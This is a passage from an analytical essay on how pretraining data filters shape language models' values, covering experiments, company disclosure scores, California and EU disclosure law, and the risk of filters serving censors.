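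Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten best answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' ten best included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

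The same difference appears in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. To find which words most distinguish two language models, Christian and colleagues gave each token this score, where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The last factor is positive if the token is more probable under Llama and negative if it is more probable under Gemma. The first factor gives little weight to tokens that neither model is likely to produce. If "Freedom" has a probability of 0.05 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama, it scores 0.63. A meaningless token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million scores only about 0.000003, though the ratio between its probabilities is a hundred times larger. Of about 85,500 tokens scored for instruction-tuned versions of the two models, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second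 lowest, just above a formatting mark.

The team also trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's training method preserves more of the original language model.

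This is good evidence that a base model's values can persist through preference training, at least in one-word answers. It doesn't show the effect of any particular filter, because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than how their developers filtered the web. Christian and colleagues write that data filtering probably shapes models' moral intuitions more than people have recognised, but they did not test this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that moral concepts form during pretraining. Base models already represent five kinds of moral concern separately, and post-training changes these representations rather than creating them.

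### Knowledge and propensities

*Deep Ignorance* doubts that filtering can remove tendencies such as rudeness. This is part of a broader hypothesis that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part can leave a lasting gap, while a model can pick up tendencies from many kinds of text. The hypothesis would explain why filtering out hazardous biology worked, while Li and colleagues and *Safety Pretraining* found that some exposure to harmful text could make a model safer.

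Suppose a filter catches 99% of the pages it targets. If a technical fact appears on 300 pages, about three remain. If 100 million pages contain insults, a million remain, which is plenty for a model to learn from.

The results on knowledge mostly fit the idea that an ability depends on specific data. In the protein study, removing only some groups of viral proteins mainly affected predictions about those groups. *Deep Ignorance* tested training on documents with false statements about the hazardous subjects and found no clear benefit over filtering alone. These documents often raised the filtered models' scores. However, filtering protects a model only until someone supplies the missing data.

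Filtering can also change a model's propensities. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices, and part of that reduction survived post-training, though adding positive examples had a much larger effect. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters made models less toxic before post-training.

A model's expectations about AI systems may also depend partly on knowledge. A blocklist can find most pages about AI because they share a vocabulary, whereas rudeness occurs in writing on every subject. The concentration of the relevant text may therefore predict a filter's effect better than whether the target is a fact or a disposition. None of these experiments varied concentration directly, so this is a conjecture.

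### Ordinary filters and the values of finished models

Unlike the filters in these experiments, quality classifiers and language thresholds don't target a chosen subject, but they remove far more text. No published study appears to have changed only an ordinary quality or language filter and then measured the values of the post-trained model.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 models with about a billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. Some differed only in the quality filter. The researchers measured how often each model found a stereotyped sentence more likely than a version that reversed the stereotype, so a model with no preference would score 50%. They then looked at what happened when a copy of DCLM's classifier kept only the best-rated tenth of a corpus. These are the changes in percentage points:

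| Corpus before the filter | CrowS-Pairs test | StereoSet test |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb and other Common Crawl text | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| DCLM-baseline | −1.85 | +1.00 |

Chance could account for much of this. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds, and their overall scores had standard deviations of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or about 1.7 and 1.2 points. If the larger models vary as much, only the rise of 3.70 points is more than twice the corresponding standard deviation, and one such result among four is weak evidence.

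The researchers did not post-train these 25 models, but in a separate model family, OLMo 2, they found that overall stereotype scores stayed fairly stable through post-training. Any effect a filter has on stereotypes might therefore last. Stereotypes are only a small part of what people mean by a model's values.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled four pretraining corpora and found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The corpora all leaned the same way on each of the eight policy issues examined, such as migration and social welfare, though on some issues certain corpora leaned more strongly than others. Models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training text (0.88 on average).

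These results suggest that curation rarely reverses the political direction of web text but may strengthen or weaken it. They don't show that filtering caused any of the differences, because the corpora also came from different sources and the study did not compare the same text before and after a filter. Ceron and colleagues also note that a correlation cannot show whether changing the data would change the model.

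Other studies had better controls but measured different outcomes. Longpre and colleagues changed only the quality filter and found more toxic output, but their models had no post-training. A study that adapted FineWeb-Edu's classifier to other languages measured knowledge of regions and cultures, not values.

A well-funded research group could afford the missing experiment. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, including post-training, so comparing two quality filters with three random seeds each would cost about $210,000. A cheaper first step would be to apply the same post-training to the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues compared, then test the models' political and moral judgments as well as their stereotypes.

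## The argument that filtering is value alignment, and what developers disclose

Developers usually describe filtering as preparation and alignment as something that begins after pretraining. Several researchers dispute that division. Their case has four steps:

1. Filters select text by standards that people can reasonably dispute.
2. The selection shapes how the trained model behaves.
3. Shaping a model's behaviour by chosen standards is what value alignment means.
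4. Filtering is therefore a form of value alignment, and developers rarely document or justify it.

Gururangan and colleagues argue that building a corpus always involves some belief about whose language is worth having, and that developers seldom justify theirs. They suggest more tentatively that GPT-3's stereotypes and hate speech are what one would expect from its filter, and leave it to later research to trace the connection. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, list pretraining filters among the three places where developers align a model, along with post-training and controls on the running model, such as hidden instructions. They use Ji and colleagues' definition of alignment as making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and point out that the outcome depends on who defines those values.

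None of these researchers sets out the whole argument, and every step in it faces a serious objection.

### Disputed standards

In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues write that data filters "will always encode ideology" about what counts as high quality. They audited a filter for captioned pictures, not web text. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. It keeps the 30% of pairs whose lists are most similar.

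The filter, which checks whether a caption fits its picture, did not treat all groups of people alike. A face-analysis program labelled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. These figures imply that the filter kept about 29% of the pictures labelled male and 25% of those labelled female. Captions with the word "person" passed more often when they also contained words for men than words for women. Hong and colleagues do not claim that CLIP alone caused such differences, since some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions.

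The word "always" is harder to defend. Almost nobody disputes the aims of many filters, such as removing garbled characters or duplicate cookie notices. Disagreement starts with the rules developers use to achieve those aims. For example, everyone may want to remove pages without real sentences, but a limit on symbols per word also removes pages of algebra.

People can dispute even the aim of a quality classifier. GPT-3's classifier learned partly from pages that Reddit users had upvoted. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 figures showing that 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. A different group would have upvoted different pages. Nearly every filter applies a standard that someone could question, but the questions range from trivial to serious.

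### Filters chosen by benchmark

Many developers would reply that they choose filters based on benchmark scores, not values. In the Datakit pipeline that Held describes, for example, a regression on benchmark scores guides how often the final model trains on each kind of text, so nobody on the team had to decide what a page of philosophy is worth compared with a page of code.

Hong and colleagues answer that benchmarks contain choices too. The developers of the CLIP filter measured its success mainly by how well the resulting models classified and retrieved images. They did not count fairness, toxic output or privacy, and according to Hong and colleagues they never justified the selection of tests. A made-up example shows how much this selection can matter:

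| | School science | Understanding informal posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with filter A | 62 | 50 | 56 |
| Model trained with filter B | 58 | 60 | 59 |

A developer who tests only school science will choose filter A, while one who averages both tests will choose filter B, and both can truthfully say that they chose the filter with the higher score.

This answer succeeds, but it is not enough to support the argument. "Value" can mean what makes a model useful or a norm about how to treat people. A preference for school science over informal posts is a value in the first sense, while value alignment normally concerns the second. A filter that a developer chose for usefulness can still affect how a model treats people, as when quality filters raised toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. But in that case the developer did not choose the model's resulting norm.

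### What survives post-training

Post-training happens after filtering and could erase its effects. Experiments that changed the training text about AI or animals had mixed results. The effect partly survived post-training in Tice and colleagues' models but disappeared in the one that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained on documents added after ordinary pretraining. They cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, who found that new fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much better.

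Brazilek and Tidmarsh also mention work by Haslett and colleagues (2025), who found that Chinese models tended to take American centre-left positions on political questions, except on topics the Chinese government censors. Post-training may have changed the answers the developers cared about and left the rest as pretraining had made them. But the developers may also have trained on text from American chatbots, which would produce the same pattern.

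Ball and Hackemann describe a related case, in which Western models censor some of their answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, although the developers probably never intended this. They attribute the censorship to the Chinese government's control over the text available for training. In effect, the state had filtered the web before any developer did, and Western post-training did not undo the result. This was not a controlled test of a filter, and Chinese web text differs from English text in more ways than censorship.

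These cases suggest that post-training can override a filter's effect when developers target that effect, and that effects nobody has noticed are the most likely to last. The same reasoning should apply to quality and language filters. Ordinary filtering therefore plausibly shapes the values of a finished model, but no published experiment has isolated the effect of these filters on those values.

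### Selection that nobody can avoid

The argument may also be too broad. If every selection of text expresses values, then training on all of Common Crawl does too, because its crawler reaches only some websites. Every language model would then have undergone value alignment, and the term would not distinguish some models from others.

Gururangan and colleagues accept that selection is inevitable. Nobody can collect a random sample of everything people have said or written, so in their view no corpus is truly general-purpose. They also doubt that borrowing methods from archives, as other researchers have proposed, would solve the problem. Archives are also shaped by beliefs about language, and colonisers' accounts have often been favoured in them over those of the people they colonised.

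Developers have to use some filter, but they can choose which one, and others can still ask why they chose it. The complaint that filtering is value alignment therefore makes more sense as a comparison between filters than as an objection to filtering. Developers can often say what they would lose by using a different filter. DCLM's developers, for example, could defend their choice of good text by pointing out that other choices gave lower test scores. A critic could then argue that the tests were too narrow or that the lower scores are worth accepting.

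### Aims and side effects

In ordinary use, alignment implies an aim. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what five companies had published about six series of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All five companies built alignment around making models helpful, harmless and truthful. Chalkidis counted only clear statements of intent as evidence of these aims, not vague remarks that a model might improve in some respect.

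By that standard, removing hate speech to make a model less abusive is alignment, and so is removing text about biological weapons to keep a model from learning about them. GPT-3's quality classifier doesn't qualify, because OpenAI wanted pages that resembled good sources, and Gururangan and colleagues themselves call its preference for writing from wealthy and urban areas an unintended consequence. Most deduplication and language identification doesn't qualify either. It is more accurate to say that these filters have value-laden side effects than to call them alignment.

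One reply is that people are responsible for effects they can foresee as well as those they want. A developer who knows that C4's word list removes harmless pages about same-sex marriage, and uses it anyway, has accepted their removal without aiming at it. This is a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation, but the removal is an aim only if the developer keeps the list because of it.

The choice of words matters in practice because a developer knows its aims and can publish them for others to debate, but it may not know about a side effect. A published policy would not show that a classifier marks down pages about food or home repairs, because nobody wrote that into the policy. To find such effects, somebody has to run the filter on text from known sources and count what it removes.

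### What companies disclose

Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that developers usually said which filters they had used but rarely why. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information about their main models. Three items cover data processing, which includes filtering. They are the methods a company uses to turn acquired data into training data, the main purpose of each method, and how the company carries it out.

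IBM earned all three points, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Anthropic cannot have earned any either. It scored at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs, and its 25% on the twelve items about acquiring data accounts for all three. Scores on two neighbouring groups of items show how little most companies reveal about training data in general:

| Company | How it acquired data (12 items) | What the data contains (5 items) |
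|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

The average score on all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had replaced many items and added companies, which explains some of the fall, but seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. AI21 Labs, for example, said in 2024 that its corpus had 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose public documents the researchers searched instead, so a low score can partly reflect a refusal to take part. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

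Even a full score would not show that a company has justified its filters. For example, a company can say it filters "to remove low-quality pages" without explaining what it considers low quality or why.

The leading laboratories' reports tend to describe filtering only in general terms. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions filtering for quality, reducing personal information, and using classifiers against harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 names deduplication and classification. Neither gives a threshold or the share of text removed. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 is more specific and describes, for example, counting "dirty words" to find adult websites missing from its blocklists. Reflection's report on Beam gives the number of tokens left after each stage, which is rare for a company that competes on the quality of its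 models.

Companies give several reasons for saying so little. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic told Wan and colleagues, in identical wording, that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive position. Google warned that details about training data could help people poison it with harmful text. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from talking about their data.

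Google's concern has some basis, since anyone can download a published classifier such as DCLM's and revise pages until they pass it. But a company could publish its criteria and the share of pages it removes from each subject without releasing the classifier. Copyright is more a reason to hide the sources of text than the rules for filtering it. IBM's full score on these items shows that a company can disclose much more and still sell models.

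Post-training is a useful comparison because companies openly call it alignment. Chalkidis asked ten questions about it, including who had chosen the aims and how the company had selected the people who rated answers. One question was about filtering these ratings, not web text. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, OpenAI frankly named the judgments of about 40 contractors and the researchers' own preferences as the source of the model's behaviour. Chalkidis found no statement about who had chosen the aims for Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Most companies' newer documents cover these questions less than the early ones did, because they concentrate on test results and new abilities.

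Critics are therefore right that developers rarely justify their filters, but the work that companies call alignment has a similar problem. Companies publish the aims of that work but often don't disclose the decisions behind them.

### What open projects leave unexplained

Wan and colleagues scored only companies, which left out the nonprofit and academic projects that publish the most. Datakit's team has released its list of 152 sources, the code that processes them and the results of its small test runs. Each entry in the list records the licence and, where possible, the exact version of a dataset. The code downloads the text from its original publisher, so anything a publisher withdraws also disappears from later versions of the corpus. Held accepts that this makes the corpus impossible to reproduce exactly. One source, a collection of program code from Hugging Face, changes regularly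 because programmers ask to have their work removed.

Other open projects have published thresholds, classifiers and rating prompts. FineWeb2's developers also released text their filters removed, so a critic can read the rejected pages in a given language and judge whether they should have been kept.

This openness has limits, because earlier projects had already filtered most of Datakit's text. A reader can see exactly what Datakit removed, but a page that an earlier classifier rejected was never in Datakit's sources. To find out why it is missing, the reader would have to trace the dataset back through each earlier project, some of which may have taken text from others.

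Open projects also tend to justify a filter by reporting that it raised benchmark scores. Gururangan and colleagues would accept this as a start, since they ask developers to state their reasons even when a source was just available or worked well. But readers can't tell from a score why a developer chose those benchmarks, or what the filter did to text that the benchmarks don't test. Someone with the code can check the filter's effects later, which is impossible with a closed corpus, but by then other developers may already have trained models on the filtered text.

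### What the law asks

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve items, such as the sources of the datasets and whether they contain personal information. Another item is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.

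The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers must name their main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. They must also describe how they respected website owners' refusals to allow text mining, and what they did to avoid or remove illegal content. Other information about processing is optional.

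The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation must cover how developers selected and curated the data, explicitly including cleaning and filtering, and their methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

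| Requirement | Who can read the answer | What it asks about filtering |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | anyone | whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |
| EU summary of training content | anyone | measures against illegal content, and respect for refusals of text mining |
| EU technical documentation | regulators | methods of selection, cleaning and filtering, and of detecting bias |

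None of these requires a developer to publish a quality filter's criteria, its threshold or the kinds of writing it removes. AB 2013 comes closest to requiring a public explanation of why data was filtered, but a developer could probably comply with one sentence about improving quality and safety. The EU requires much more detail in its technical documentation, which could show an official how a filter works but isn't available to members of the public, such as novelists or speakers of regional dialects. Ball and Hackemann suggest extending the EU's requirements, and want developers to release their data and policies at least to independent auditors.

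Wan and colleagues expected the EU's template to make companies more open from 2026 on. It may well make them more open about where their text comes from, but it gives them little reason to say more about quality filters.

### Filters as a tool for censors

Someone who accepts that filtering is alignment might conclude that developers should deliberately choose the values their filters apply. Ball and Hackemann warn that a method that removes instructions for building bombs can also remove the history of a massacre. They call alignment methods dual-use, like nuclear physics, and want researchers to plan for deliberate misuse.

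They recognise that countries disagree about the limits of free speech, so they define misuse narrowly. It includes uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, and uses that serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

Filtering before pretraining is the hardest of Ball and Hackemann's three methods for a censor to use. It requires control of the whole training process, enormous computing power and a new model for every major change, whereas a company can rewrite a chatbot's hidden instructions in minutes. But filtering has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat a fact it never read unless somebody supplies it later. Ball and Hackemann expect keyword lists to work best against particular facts and events, and expect that removing a whole viewpoint takes a classifier. The experiments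 on hazardous biology support their claim about keyword lists.

Most of their evidence comes from China. Rules from August 2023 require AI output there to reflect "socialist core values". According to a 2024 article in the *Financial Times*, Chinese companies begin by filtering problematic material out of their training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. In 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, where developers share datasets.

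This is good evidence that a government wants to control training text, but it does not show how well the filters work. Many of the documented refusals seem to come from controls applied after filtering. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. The model could write the first answer, so filtering had evidently not kept the relevant knowledge out of it.

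Missing knowledge would also be harder to notice than a refusal. Users who see an answer vanish know that somebody has interfered, but if an event is missing from the training data, they may assume the model just has a gap, as models often do on obscure subjects. Existing tests for suppressed information mostly cover narrow topics such as Chinese censorship. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that outsiders can run without a company's help. They also argue for keeping many competing models available, so that users who discover that one is censored can turn to another.

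Ball and Hackemann discuss two opposing views. One is that the danger is exaggerated, because a government can censor AI more easily by banning foreign models, and courts in democracies protect free speech. They reply that legal protection depends on governments that are willing and able to enforce it, and that American law may even protect a private company that slants its own model. The other view is that researchers should stop working on alignment, because adults can decide for themselves what to read. They reject this mainly because models without safeguards have already harmed people and more capable ones could do worse.

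The warning about censorship complicates the case against unexamined filters without refuting it. A word list that nobody has thought about can suppress writing about gay people as effectively as one that a censor designed, so leaving values out of the discussion would not protect anyone. But giving developers better tools for choosing values also gives those tools to governments that control developers. Disclosure helps against careless filtering and a company's private agenda, but it helps much less against a state that can order a company to keep its filters secret.

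### Proposals for disclosure

The simplest proposal is to publish what a filter removes, so that critics can judge the filter by its results rather than by the developer's account of its purpose. Publishing everything is risky because rejected text includes stolen personal information and abusive material, and filters for such material are unreliable. Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of the 12.8 billion pairs in their dataset came from pornographic, violent or extremist websites, even after the dataset had been filtered to remove such content. An earlier dataset of the same kind, LAION-5B, went offline in 2023 after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it.

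Developers could avoid most of this danger by publishing counts and a checked sample of removed pages. If the text came from Common Crawl, they could also publish their filtering code and the names of the snapshots. The pages are already public, so a researcher could run the filter and recover the rejected text without the developer redistributing it. That would not work for companies that use their own crawlers.

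Another proposal is to audit filters before using them. Gururangan and colleagues want a shared collection of tests that would show what different filters exclude, including standard checks for well-known biases. Hong and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new filter test it for bias, and that outside auditors examine the whole model-building process. Early audits matter because a corpus can spread quickly and because correcting a filter after training may require training the model again.

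Such audits need information about who wrote a text, and collecting it can do harm. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking writers' backgrounds at scale would be invasive surveillance. Guessing those backgrounds from names, faces or vocabulary avoids asking people but produces errors. One program, for example, mistook song lyrics for everyday African American English. Auditors can avoid profiling the whole web by using collections whose origin is known, such as school newspapers.

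Some researchers also want the people affected by filters to help set the criteria. Hong and colleagues recommend designing filters with users' needs in mind, and Gururangan and colleagues call on developers to seek out writers and viewpoints that existing corpora neglect. Written specifications like Liang's would make it easier for outsiders to take part.

Participation raises its own disputes about who may speak for a group, and different groups will want different things, including to be left out. A single corpus cannot satisfy everyone, which is one reason Gururangan and colleagues suggest giving up the idea of a general-purpose corpus. Developers could then build corpora for stated uses and justify each filter by the model's purpose. The largest developers instead sell one model for nearly every purpose, so a single set of filters affects people who had no say in it and who want very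 different things from the model.
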